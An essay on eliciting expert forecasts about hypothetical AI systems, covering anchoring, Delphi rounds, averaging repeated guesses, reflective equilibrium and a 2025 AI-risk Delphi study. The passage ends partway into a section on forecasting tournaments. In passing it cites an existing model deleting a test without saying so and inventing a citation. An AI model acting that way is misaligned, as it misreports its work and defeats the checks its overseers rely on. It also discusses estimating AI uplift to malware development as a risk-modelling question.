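# Asking experts about hypothetical AI systems: first answers, anchoring and repeated reflection

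## What experts are asked to imagine, and how existing systems shape the first answer

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for turning what experts know into probabilities or quantities. Analysts in fields from nuclear safety to terrorism studies use it when they have too little data to calculate an answer, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of a workshop on estimating the harm that artificial intelligence might do. In AI research, many of the questions put to experts concern systems that nobody has built.

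One such question comes from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Experts imagine a "theoretical LLM" (a large language model, the type of AI inside chatbots such as ChatGPT). The hardest coding task it can solve is a specific one from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems for AI systems. The experts estimate how likely it is that a cybercrime group with full access to this model could develop a particular type of malware.

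To answer, a respondent has to supply a picture of the system, a picture of the world around it, and a number.

The question tells experts little about the model beyond the hardest task it can solve. The risk modellers define "hardest" to mean that the model solves this task more than nine times out of ten, solves easier ones too, and mostly fails at anything harder. They encourage the experts to infer what else such a model could do. An expert might have to judge, for example, whether it could keep a project going for a week or notice that its code fails on the victim's machines. Two experts can therefore read the same task description and imagine quite different systems.

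Experts also have to imagine the world in which the model would be used, including how skilled the criminals are, how much time they have, and which defences would keep working however good the model gets. The modellers help by giving them base rates, incident reports and similar past cases.

The expert then has to give a number. An expert may feel sure that the model would greatly help the criminals but have no idea whether that means 20% or 60%. The modellers ask for a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. If one expert says 30% and another says 60%, they may disagree about the model or about criminals, or they may share the same impression and put different numbers on it.

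The theoretical LLM is a *hypothetical system*, an AI system that a question describes by what it can do, whether or not it exists yet. The malware question is a *conditional forecast*, a forecast of one thing assuming another is true. It helps the modellers estimate *uplift*, the improvement in a person's speed, output or success from using an AI system.

A respondent's *first answer* is the judgement they give before discussion, feedback or a second request. Their *considered answer* is the judgement they give after reflection, feedback or clarification. Delphi studies, for instance, put the same questions to a panel in several rounds. The answers have reached *stability* when another round no longer changes them much, though the panel may still be divided or everyone may be wrong. A *framing effect* is a change in the answers caused by the wording or response format when the subject of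 the question stays the same.

Some studies also question *superforecasters*, generalists whom the organisers choose for their accuracy on earlier short-run questions. Specialists' advantage over them is smaller than it looks, because knowing a lot about AI doesn't give someone a record of forecasts marked right or wrong. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, point out that experts have no such record in predicting artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, experts struggle to give informed judgements without prior data to calibrate on. The data they do have concerns existing systems, so they tend to start from those.

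### The wheel of fortune

An *anchor* is the value or example from which a respondent starts. *Anchoring* is the anchor's influence on a judgement beyond what its relevance justifies, though psychologists often use the word for any influence at all. The classic experiment fits both definitions because its anchor was irrelevant.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65, even though the subjects had seen the number come from a wheel. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

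A second experiment in the same article is closer to an AI expert's situation because the subjects weren't given a number to start from. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 on the blackboard, and the other saw the same numbers in descending order. Five seconds is enough for a few multiplications, and the students seem to have guessed upward from their partial result. The median estimate was 512 in the ascending group and 2,250 in the descending group. The right answer is 40,320, so neither group adjusted nearly enough. An expert who pictures the AI model she used this morning and then adds something for progress is doing much the same thing, except that she has no way to calculate the right answer.

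Asking for a range instead of a single figure does not eliminate anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman report that when people state intervals that should contain the truth 98% of the time, the truth falls outside them in about 30% of cases. They attribute this at least partly to people starting from their best guess and adjusting too little in either direction.

To test the idea, they took 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, and asked one group to name values that the true figure had 9 to 1 odds of falling above or below. A second group saw the first group's median values and stated the odds. If the way of asking made no difference, the second group's odds should also have been 9 to 1, but their median was 3 to 1. Naming values made people too sure of themselves, as events to which the first group gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. Stating odds made people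 too cautious, as events to which the second group gave an average chance of 34% happened 26% of the time.

In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten pooled 2,601 effect sizes from the literature and found a large overall effect, with groups differing by 0.825 standard deviations (Hedges' g). The effect stayed large after they adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But they found smaller effects, or none, when the anchor was a random number, and effects were also smaller when people had incentives to be accurate. Both findings fit poorly with the wheel of fortune experiment. People seem to be influenced most by numbers that they think might be informative.

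### Why estimates stay near the anchor

The original explanation is *insufficient adjustment*. People start at the anchor, move in the direction they think is right, and stop too early. In one version, which the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich developed for anchors that people generate themselves, they stop at the first value that seems acceptable. That value would be at the edge of their plausible range nearest the anchor, while their best guess lies somewhere in the middle.

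If people adjust from an anchor only until they reach the near edge of their plausible range, those who know less will tend to stay closer to the anchor. Lee and Morewedge (2021) separate the width of a person's plausible range, which they call noise, from how much the person under-corrects within it, which they call bias. If two people both stop at the near edge, the one with vaguer knowledge ends up closer to the anchor because her range is wider, even though she is no more biased. Plausible ranges for the effects of an AI system that does not exist are very wide.

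Researchers have also offered other explanations for why people stop adjusting early. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) attributes it to a reluctance to make adjustments that feel extreme. The experimenters used the last digit of each participant's phone number to manipulate how extreme an adjustment seemed. In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder and colleagues (2017) argue that stopping early can be rational, because thinking takes time and effort, and at some point moving further from the anchor is no longer worth it.

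The main rival to insufficient adjustment as an explanation of anchoring is *selective recall*. On this account, considering whether the anchor could be the answer makes people recall facts that fit it, and those facts are still in mind when they make their own estimate. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked some people whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, and others whether he died before or after 140. Both ages were clearly implausible, but the first group went on to guess an average age of 50 and the second 67. People also took longer to reach their own estimate after an implausible anchor, which fits the theory, since people can recall few useful facts that fit an absurd number.

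The two explanations can both be true, and they suggest different remedies. Someone who stops adjusting too early needs a reason to keep going, while someone who has recalled mostly one-sided evidence needs to think of evidence on the other side. Asking people to consider the opposite of their first view is one of the more reliable ways to weaken anchoring. One-sided recall seems the more serious problem for questions about AI. An expert who asks herself whether a hypothetical system would differ much from the current one will remember the current one's failures in detail, such as a citation it invented or a test it deleted without saying so, but she has no memories of the hypothetical system's successes to weigh against them.

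Professional experience does not make people immune to anchoring. Experienced trial judges give sentences that lean towards what the prosecutor demands. The chapter *Anchoring effect* introduces this finding with the example of a judge who has just heard a demand for 34 months. Keller Center's *Thinking, Fast and Slow in Real Estate Sales* describes an experiment in which estate agents visited a real house and received a thick booklet about it. The experimenters had raised the asking price in half of the booklets and lowered it in the rest, and the agents who saw the higher price valued the house more highly. Unlike a random number, though, an asking price normally does tell an agent something about a house.

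### A formula for the pull, and how to undo it

A simple model treats the answer as a weighted average:

x = (1 − w)a + w·t

Here x is the answer the person gives, a is the anchor, and t is the answer the person's other evidence supports. The weight w runs from 0, where the person repeats the anchor, to 1, where the anchor has no influence.

If a and w are known, one can work backwards to t. Subtracting a from both sides gives x − a = w(t − a), so the distance the person moved is a fraction w of the distance their other evidence called for. Dividing by w and adding a back gives the correction:

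t = a + (x − a)/w

Suppose the question is about a *progress multiplier*, meaning how many times faster AI research advances with given AI systems than without them. A researcher thinks existing systems give a multiplier of 1.2. She says 3 for a much more capable hypothetical system, so she has moved 1.8 from her anchor. If w is 0.6, the correction gives 1.2 + 1.8/0.6 = 4.2. If w is 0.9, it gives 1.2 + 1.8/0.9 = 3.2.

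Those rather different forecasts come from the same answer and differ only because of w. An error in w matters more when w is small, because the correction divides by w. The averaging is also an assumption. Someone who thinks about speed-ups in proportions ("two and a half times what we have now") may be averaging on a logarithmic scale. The corrected values are then about 5.5 for w = 0.6 and 3.3 for w = 0.9.

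So where does w come from? A single answer cannot reveal it, since one equation cannot settle both w and t. The trick is to give different anchors to different groups. If the groups are alike, their other evidence should support the same t on average, and t drops out when one group's equation is subtracted from the other's. What remains is

(x_high − x_low)/(a_high − a_low) = 1 − w

The left-hand side is the *anchoring index* from Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), with the groups' median estimates as the x values. It is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if the groups repeat them. Jacowitz and Kahneman chose the anchors by asking a separate calibration group for estimates without an anchor, then taking the 15th and 85th percentiles of its answers.

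One of their questions was about the length of the Mississippi. *What have I just done?*, a later article on anchoring, reports that some people first had to say whether the river is longer or shorter than 70 miles, and others whether it is longer or shorter than 2,000. Their median estimates were 300 and 1,500 miles. The estimates differ by 1,200 miles and the anchors by 1,930, so the index is about 0.62 and w is about 0.38. The same calculation for the wheel of fortune gives 20/55, an index of about 0.36 and a w of 0.64.

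The Mississippi question also allows a rough check on the correction, because the calibration group answered without an anchor. Its median was 800 miles. Applying the formula to the anchored answers gives a t of about 680 miles, which is fairly close for so crude a model, and much closer than the anchored answers of 300 and 1,500. But the river is more than 2,300 miles long. The correction recovers roughly what people would have believed without an anchor, and that belief was too low by a factor of about three. The people given the "high" anchor of 2,000 miles came closest to the true length. An AI forecast corrected in this way has the same limitation, because t is only as good as the expert's other evidence.

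A w from one setting also can't safely be applied to another. The two classic questions give different values (0.38 and 0.64), and in their meta-analysis, Schley and Weingarten attribute about 94% of the variation among results to real differences between studies and the rest to chance. Applying a group's w to one expert is even less safe. Röseler, Weber and colleagues analyzed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*. Correcting a named researcher's 3 to a 4.2 would require knowing that researcher's own w, which psychologists have trouble measuring in the laboratory.

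### When the anchor is also evidence

A more basic problem is that even a perfect measurement of w would not show how much of that weight is an error. The number on a wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so any weight it gets is an error. But an existing AI system is probably the best single piece of evidence anyone has about what the next one will be like, so an expert would be wrong to ignore it.

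Consider how a careful Bayesian would answer, that is, someone who combines sources of evidence according to how reliable each one is. Existing systems suggest to her a multiplier of a, with an uncertainty she can express as a variance V_a. This variance is large if she thinks the hypothetical system might be very unlike the existing ones. Her other evidence, such as reasoning about which research tasks the new system could take over, suggests t, with variance V_t. If both uncertainties have the usual bell shape and are independent, her best estimate is

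x = (1 − w)a + w·t, with w = V_a/(V_a + V_t)

The same formula gives w = 0.6 when V_a is 3 and V_t is 2, so a researcher with a = 1.2 and t = 4.2 should answer 3. Changing her answer to 4.2 would discard everything she knows about existing systems. A colleague who should have answered 4.2 but stopped adjusting upward too soon, at 3, would give the same answer.

In one part of their article, Tversky and Kahneman argue that people's predictions move too far from the average on weak evidence. If descriptions of companies contain no information about profits, the right prediction is the same for every company, such as the average profit. In one study, some subjects read a description of a student teacher's practice lesson and rated the lesson, while others predicted from the same description how good the teacher would be five years later. The predictions were just as extreme as the ratings, although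 a single lesson is weak evidence about a career. A respondent who reads an impressive description of a hypothetical AI system could make the same mistake and treat a vivid list of abilities as evidence of their effects. So it isn't safe to assume that first answers always err on the side of the familiar.

What matters, then, is the gap between the weight a person gives to the other evidence and the weight it deserves. Call the deserved weight w*. The answer the person should have given is

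a + (w*/w)(x − a)

If the researcher's w is 0.6 and w* is 1 because the anchor is worthless, her answer of 3 should be fully corrected to 4.2. If w* is 0.8, she should have said 3.6, and if it is also 0.6, her answer needs no correction. If w* is 0.5, her answer is too far from existing systems and should come down to 2.7. The groups-and-anchors method estimates w but not w*.

In familiar domains, researchers can find w* from recorded outcomes. With a few hundred houses, for instance, an economist can compare asking prices with eventual sale prices and work out how much weight an asking price deserves alongside floor area, location and other features. Agents who give it more weight than that are anchoring. Without the sale prices, even the estate-agent experiment is ambiguous, because the agents had no reason to suspect that the experimenters had altered the asking price, and a sensible agent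 would have given it some weight.

Experts' estimates about hypothetical AI systems can't be checked against a known outcome, as an appraisal can be checked against a sale price. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. A researcher may be anchoring or may be weighing her evidence well, and we can't tell which from her answer alone.

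An experiment could still detect part of the error. Researchers could recruit experts who all know the same existing systems, remind half of them of a weak system and the other half of a strong one, and then ask everyone the same question about a hypothetical system. The reminder adds nothing to what the experts know, so it should not affect their answers, and any difference between the halves is anchoring in the strict sense. That difference would be only a lower bound on the error, because if the whole panel relies too heavily on the same familiar systems regardless of the reminder, both halves will give the same answer and the experiment will miss the error.

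## Asking again until answers settle: Delphi rounds and second guesses

A single answer can't show whether a researcher is anchoring, so a natural next step is to ask her again and see whether she changes her mind. People who collect expert judgements have done this systematically since the early 1950s, when analysts at RAND needed estimates about nuclear war and had very little data. Psychologists later tried it on a smaller scale by asking one person the same question twice.

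### How a Delphi study works

In RAND's *Delphi method*, a panel of experts answers questions in several rounds without meeting. Its developers disliked the name because it sounded slightly occult.

In *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer describe an early trial with seven experts, four of them economists. The experts took the position of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs would cut American munitions output by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. Over five questionnaires, the experimenters asked the experts how they had arrived at their numbers and what information would help, then passed on the facts and considerations they raised without naming who had raised them. The final estimates ranged from 167 to 360.

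Later studies follow a more standard routine. Each panel member first answers alone, preferably with reasons. A facilitator sends everyone a summary, typically the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, along with the reasons but no names. When RAND used the method for technology forecasts in the 1960s, anyone whose answer fell outside the middle half had to explain why. Panel members read the summary and reasons, then either change or repeat their answers, and the facilitator prepares a new summary for the next round.

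Because answers are anonymous, a junior panel member doesn't know when she is contradicting the most famous person on the panel, and that person can abandon an answer without embarrassment. Some newer procedures, such as the IDEA protocol, give up part of this protection by letting experts talk to each other between two private answers.

### Does the panel get closer to the truth?

Nobody has been able to check the estimates of the number of bombs, so Dalkey used almanac questions, such as how many telephones there were in Africa, to test whether Delphi improves accuracy. The experimenter can look up the answers, but the panelists have to guess them from related things they know.

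*The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion* (1969) covers ten experiments with 14 groups of 11 to 30 people, mostly students. They gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. More often than not, groups became more accurate when they exchanged anonymous summaries and less accurate when they discussed the questions face to face.

Dalkey also found that "holdouts", who kept their first answers, tended to be more accurate than "swingers", who moved towards the group. If people who know less change their answers more, the group's answer can move towards the answers of those who know more, even though nobody has told the panel who those people are.

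Conformity alone would not have this effect. Suppose the true value is 50 and five people answer 10, 20, 30, 48 and 52. They all see the median, 30, and move halfway towards it, giving 20, 25, 30, 39 and 41. The range has halved from 42 to 21, but the median is still 30, and the two people who were nearly right are now off by about 10. The median improves only if someone's answer crosses it. If the two well-informed people keep their answers and their reasons persuade the others to answer 40, the median rises to 40. So a panel can converge a great deal without learning anything, and the useful changes probably come more from hearing the reasons than from seeing the median.

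Around 2000, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed other researchers' experiments on the Delphi method. Delphi groups beat the simple average of people's private answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they won five, lost one and tied two. Rowe and Wright found no clear advantage over other structured ways of combining judgements. They noted that many experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, and gave participants only a statistic as feedback, without the reasons a real Delphi panel would see. These differences could make the method look worse than it is, or mean that the results don't carry over to experts at all.

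In *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991), Fred Woudenberg found no good evidence that Delphi is more accurate than other methods, and he attributed the agreement it produces mainly to pressure to conform. An experiment by Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer, in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology* (1975), gives this explanation some support. They showed a panel a false summary of its own first answers, and the panel's next answers moved towards it, which suggests that the median reported back to a panel can also act as an anchor.

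On questions like Dalkey's, a Delphi panel's last answer is probably somewhat better than the average of its first ones. The case is weaker for hypothetical AI systems. The people in Dalkey's groups who kept their answers tended to be right because some people knew more about telephones than others, but someone who won't change their answer about what an unbuilt system could do may just be stubborn.

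### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to fix the number of rounds in advance, usually at two or three, because experts are busy and some drop out each round. Some facilitators instead continue until the panel agrees closely enough or its answers stop changing.

Stability and consensus are easy to confuse, because a panel that has reached one has often reached the other. Suppose 20 experts estimate the chance that criminals will use a certain hypothetical system in a major attack:

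| Estimated chance | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 10% to under 30% | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 30% to under 50% | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% or more | 3 | 8 | 9 |

Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer measure how much such a panel has changed between two rounds by taking the difference in each row, adding up the differences without their signs, and halving the total. They halve it because an expert who changes her answer is counted twice, once in the row she leaves and once in the row she joins. Between rounds 1 and 2 the differences are 4, 5, 4 and 5, which add up to 18, so the net change is nine experts, or 45% of the panel. Between rounds 2 and 3 they are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the net change is one expert, or 5%. They count a net change under 15% as stable, so the facilitator can stop after round 3.

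The panel's answers have settled, but into two camps. A facilitator who waited for consensus would have to keep running rounds, perhaps until the experts gave in or stopped replying. If she reported only the median, her figure would fall between the camps, where few experts' answers lie.

Experts can also agree with each other while their answers are still changing. For example, all 20 experts could choose 10–30% in one round and 30–50% in the next. A facilitator who stops at consensus would stop after the first of those rounds and never learn that the experts would have changed their answers.

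The measure counts only net changes, so it misses changes that cancel out. If the nine experts in the top row and the nine in the bottom row of round 3 swapped places in a fourth round, the table would look the same and the calculated change would be zero. It's safer to track each expert's answers as well.

Experts seem likely to stay divided on questions about future AI even after their answers settle. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training in the same organisation who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. They argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values more than they need a consensus. More rounds of summaries won't necessarily show this, which is one reason for having opposed camps discuss AI at greater length.

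### Asking one person twice

Panel members change their answers partly because of what other people say. To measure the effect of simply being asked again, each person must answer twice without hearing from the others.

In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked everyone, without warning, for a second, different guess. They asked 255 people right after the first set and the other 173 three weeks later.

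The second guesses were less accurate than the first, but the average of the two was more accurate than either. Averaging two immediate guesses gave about a tenth of the benefit of averaging with another person's guess. When the second guess was made three weeks later, averaging gave about a third of that benefit. Vul and Pashler concluded that a person's guess is something like a random draw from a range of values she finds plausible. A second draw therefore adds a little new information, and it adds more once she has forgotten the first.

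Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tried to get the same benefit without the wait. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), they had students estimate the dates of 40 historical events. Half of the students then just gave a second estimate. The other half first had to assume that their original estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether those reasons meant it was too high or too low, and base a second estimate on that. Averaging the two estimates reduced the error by about 4% in this group and by only 0.3% in the other. Averaging with another student's estimate would have reduced it by about 7%. Chris White and John Antonakis later disputed how Herzog and Hertwig had calculated the gain, and the two defended their method, but the gain is small even by Herzog and Hertwig's own figures.

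To see when averaging helps, suppose the true value is 50 and someone guesses 40, then 55. The average is 47.5, which is off by 2.5 and closer than either guess. If the second guess is 44 instead, the average is 42, which is closer than the first guess but further off than the second.

The average beats both guesses only if they fall on opposite sides of the truth and the larger error is less than three times the smaller one. If the true value is 50, guesses of 40 and 52 average 46, which is off by 4, while the second guess was off by 2. But the person doesn't know which of her guesses is better, and averaging them is no worse than tossing a coin to choose between them, even when both fall on the same side of the truth. Guesses of 40 and 44 average 42, which is off by 8, the same error she could expect from the coin toss.

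An anchor makes it likely that both guesses will fall on the same side. Write each guess as the truth plus a bias b that stays the same and some random noise with variance σ². If the noise in different guesses is independent, the expected squared error of the average of n guesses is

b² + σ²/n

Suppose an anchor pulls someone's guesses down so that they centre on 42 when the truth is 50, with a standard deviation of 6. The expected squared error is 64 + 36 = 100 for one guess, 64 + 18 = 82 for the average of two, and 64 + 3.6 = 67.6 for the average of ten. Averaging more guesses reduces only the scatter around 42, so the expected squared error can never go below 64.

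Dennie van Dolder and Martijn van den Assem found this limit in 1.2 million entries to guessing competitions with prizes, which they analysed for *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (2018). Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, and the improvement was larger when more time had passed between guesses. But the average of a large number of guesses by one person was barely better than the average of two guesses by different people.

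Averaging with other people's guesses helps more than averaging one's own because people have different biases, which partly cancel out. This works well for the casino guesses, but less well for a panel of AI researchers who all use the same few models at work. If those familiar systems bias everyone in the same direction, averaging over the panel won't remove that part of the error, and neither will averaging one person's guesses.

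### Arguing against the anchor

One way to reduce the bias itself is to ask people to *consider the opposite*. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this in the 1980s on people with strong views about the death penalty, who were reading studies for and against its deterrent effect. Telling them to be fair and unbiased made little difference, but they became noticeably more even-handed when asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

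Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer used the idea against anchoring in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000). An experimenter took a ten-year-old car to German mechanics and dealers and asked what it was worth. He told some that he thought it should be about 5,000 marks, and others 2,800. The experts valued it at roughly 3,560 marks after the high figure and 2,520 after the low one. He told other experts that a friend thought his figure was too high (or too low), and asked them what argued against it before they gave their own valuations. These were about 3,130 marks after the high figure and 2,780 after the low one. The gap between the high and low groups fell from about 1,040 marks to 350, which reduced the anchoring index from 0.47 to 0.16.

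That is a large improvement for one extra question, though some anchoring remained. The number of counter-arguments people have to find also matters. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker studied hindsight bias, the feeling, after learning that an event happened, that one could have predicted it. Asking people for ten ways things might have turned out differently made the bias worse. The participants struggled to think of ten, and seem to have concluded that the other outcomes weren't very likely.

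The same could happen with hypothetical AI systems. A researcher has to invent reasons why such a system might be far more useful than today's, whereas a mechanic can point to rust as a reason why a car is worth less than 5,000 marks. If the researcher struggles to think of reasons, she may feel surer of her first answer.

Asking experts to consider the opposite may also give it more weight than it deserves. The experimenters had chosen both car prices to mislead, so moving away from them was usually a good idea. Existing AI systems, however, are real evidence, and arguing against it could push a sensible forecast too far. A more balanced request would ask for one reason why the answer might be too low and one why it might be too high.

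### What to do with the first answer

When a panel's answers change between rounds, Delphi studies normally report the last round. Vul and Pashler's results suggest that discarding the earlier answers might be a mistake. Their subjects' second guesses were less accurate than their first, but the average of the two was more accurate than either guess alone.

Some researchers treat first answers as independent data that should be protected. After an expert has seen the panel's median, nobody can find out what she would have said without it. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students the same questions about Swiss geography and crime five times, and let some of them see other people's estimates between rounds. Seeing the estimates made the students' answers more alike and the students more confident, but did not reliably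 make the group more accurate.

Defenders of revision can reply with Dalkey's holdouts. If the better-informed people move less, the group gains from the exchange even though its members' answers are no longer independent. Defenders can also point out that an expert's first answer may rest on a misunderstanding of the question, and independence does not make such an answer useful. A facilitator can satisfy both sides by recording each expert's first answer privately and then allowing revisions. The main disagreement is then over which set of answers to report as the headline result.

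A second school treats first answers as biased readings that an analyst should adjust, much as you can use a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high if you subtract the two kilos. On this view, experts shouldn't try to correct their own answers, because they will do so by an unknown amount and the analyst will no longer know how much to adjust. The weighted-average correction for anchoring is an adjustment of this kind. But without known outcomes to measure the bias against, the analyst is adjusting the expert's guess by another guess, usually the analyst's own.

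For a third school, a first answer is raw material that counts only after reflection. The philosophical model for this is *reflective equilibrium*. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman asked what justifies our rules of reasoning and answered that we adjust rules and particular inferences to each other. We give up a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we aren't willing to give up. John Rawls applied the method to justice, and in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he gave it its name. He starts from judgements that people make in good conditions, leaving out those they make when they are hesitant, upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. (Rawls calls these starting points "considered judgments", so in his usage the word describes what goes into the process, not what comes out.)

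Suppose a researcher gives a cybercrime group a 60% chance of developing a piece of malware with the help of a hypothetical model. She also believes that the group would have to get through three stages, with a 50% chance of passing each one it reaches. Those beliefs imply an overall chance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, not 60%. She can lower the 60%, raise her estimates for the stages, or decide that the group could skip a stage. She reaches an equilibrium when her judgements fit together and she no longer wants to change any of them.

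She gave her first answer without checking it against these other beliefs, and she would take back the 60% after two minutes' thought. So there's a good case for not holding her to it or quoting it as her view.

### Can reflection settle on a mistake?

The malware example shows how this can happen. The researcher could resolve the conflict by accepting 12.5%, or by keeping her 60% and raising the chance at each stage to about 84%, since 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 is roughly 0.6. Both sets of beliefs are consistent, but at most one is close to the truth. If the 60% was an anchor, she may find it easier to raise the stage estimates than to give it up.

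Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett made a more general objection in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Inductive Reasoning* (1980). Many people commit the gambler's fallacy of thinking that tails becomes more likely after a long run of heads, and some of them will endorse it as a rule after thinking it over. Their rule fits their particular inferences, so they would be justified by Goodman's standard, which seems absurd. Richard Brandt argued that a set of beliefs can be as coherent as a good novel, so coherence adds support only if some of the beliefs were credible to begin with.

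The most common reply is that the gambler hasn't reflected on enough. Norman Daniels distinguishes a *narrow* equilibrium, which covers a person's judgements and the rules that fit them, from a *wide* one, which also includes background theories and the best opposing arguments. A gambler who had to make his rule fit probability theory and a record of a few thousand coin tosses would probably give it up. Stich and Nisbett themselves suggested using the equilibrium experts reach instead of one's own. L. Jonathan Cohen replied that people who commit such fallacies are making slips, like someone who garbles a sentence in a language he speaks well, and don't hold the faulty rule. Others accept that an equilibrium can be wrong but say we have nothing better, because any method of correcting our judgements relies on other judgements we accept.

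This last reply is stronger in ethics than in forecasting. If a theory of justice can be checked only against further judgements, a stable and well-informed equilibrium may be the best anyone can do. But a forecast about AI will turn out right or wrong whatever the panel thinks. The wide version still seems useful here, since it requires the forecaster to consider base rates, measurements and the arguments of people who disagree with her. That new material improves her forecast. When she stops changing her mind, it shows only that she has finished considering the material she had.

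An expert's considered answer is usually better evidence of what she believes than her first answer. Whether it's also better evidence about AI depends on why she changed it. It's a good sign if someone clarified the question or she learned a new fact, and a much weaker one if she was responding to the panel's median.

### Three rounds on the risks of AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a three-round Delphi process to collect the judgements of 272 AI experts from 37 countries on 24 types of risk. Researchers from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland led the study. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts (79%) completed all three.

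For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They did this once assuming that nobody takes extra measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The team chose a five-year horizon partly because it feared that a shorter one, such as three years, would anchor experts too heavily on current capabilities.

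Without extra measures, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average chance was 21.5%, and it fell to about 12% with pragmatic efforts. Most experts' expected level of harm was around the middle of the scale, but they disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic harm was.

The team fixed the number of rounds instead of waiting for answers to settle. It considered criteria based on stability but decided that readers would find them harder to interpret. For questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, consensus on a five-point scale required at least 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median and a majority to be on the median itself. That majority is defined as more than 60% in the Methods section but more than 50% in a supplement.

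The panel met the consensus rule 81% of the time when the median rating of a group such as AI users was "extremely vulnerable" (5 out of 5), compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable" (3 out of 5). Saeri and colleagues interpret this as experts agreeing most about who is highly vulnerable, but some of the difference comes from how medians work. The median can only be 5 if more than half of the answers are 5, so these ratings automatically pass the majority test under the 50% version. A median of 3 doesn't require most answers to be 3, because answers spread evenly from 1 to 5 also have a median of 3.

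The main text doesn't give the typical size of a revision between rounds or the share of experts who revised their answers. This is unfortunate, because the design was well suited to measuring both. In the second and third rounds, experts saw histograms of the panel's earlier answers and could read other people's comments, with summaries above them.

The published comments show that some experts revised their answers and others refused to. One raised governments and regulators to "highly responsible" for AI that works worse for some groups than for others, reasoning that only they can set binding standards. Another read the comments on competition between AI developers and was willing to change their answer, having come to think that quite severe harms could start with companies cutting corners on safety. A third kept regulators at "minimally responsible" for fraud, arguing that blaming them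 would be like holding judges responsible for crimes. On people's overreliance on AI, one expert wrote "I stand by my prior estimates", while another moved away from the panel, raising several vulnerability ratings because the other experts' seemed too low, which is hard to explain as conformity. But the team picked the excerpts for being representative, distinct, concrete and clear, so counting them wouldn't show how common each reaction was.

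Some comments suggest that another round would not have helped. On security flaws in AI systems, one expert objected that the others were rating how badly users would suffer rather than how exposed users are to attack. Questions about the welfare of AI systems worked least well. The harm scale did not cover harm to an AI, experts interpreted the questions differently, and the team left the results out of its main figures.

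Even a figure for how much answers changed between rounds would need careful interpretation. To save time, the survey form already contained each expert's answers from the previous round, so skipping a question counted as confirming the earlier answer. Vul and Pashler found that a second guess helped most when people had forgotten their first, but these experts could see theirs on the screen. Also, 58 experts didn't finish, and a panel can look more settled just because people who disagreed with it have left. The team has made its data public, and anyone who uses them to measure stability should start with the 214 experts who stayed to the end and track each one's answers separately.

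## Weeks of argument between sceptics and the concerned

Experts on a Delphi panel can read each other's comments but have little chance to question each other about them. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make forecasts and how to improve them, has twice given people who disagree about AI a long time to argue, and the participants barely changed their forecasts either time.

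### Four months and a reward for persuading

FRI held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, answered dozens of questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked in teams through four stages of deliberation, and each team wrote up the main arguments its members had made. According to Rose Hadshar, who summarised the forecasts of AI timelines with FRI, the tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive write-ups that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

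According to Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the hope was that experts would bring knowledge and superforecasters skill at predicting, and that with prize money at stake they would converge on good forecasts.

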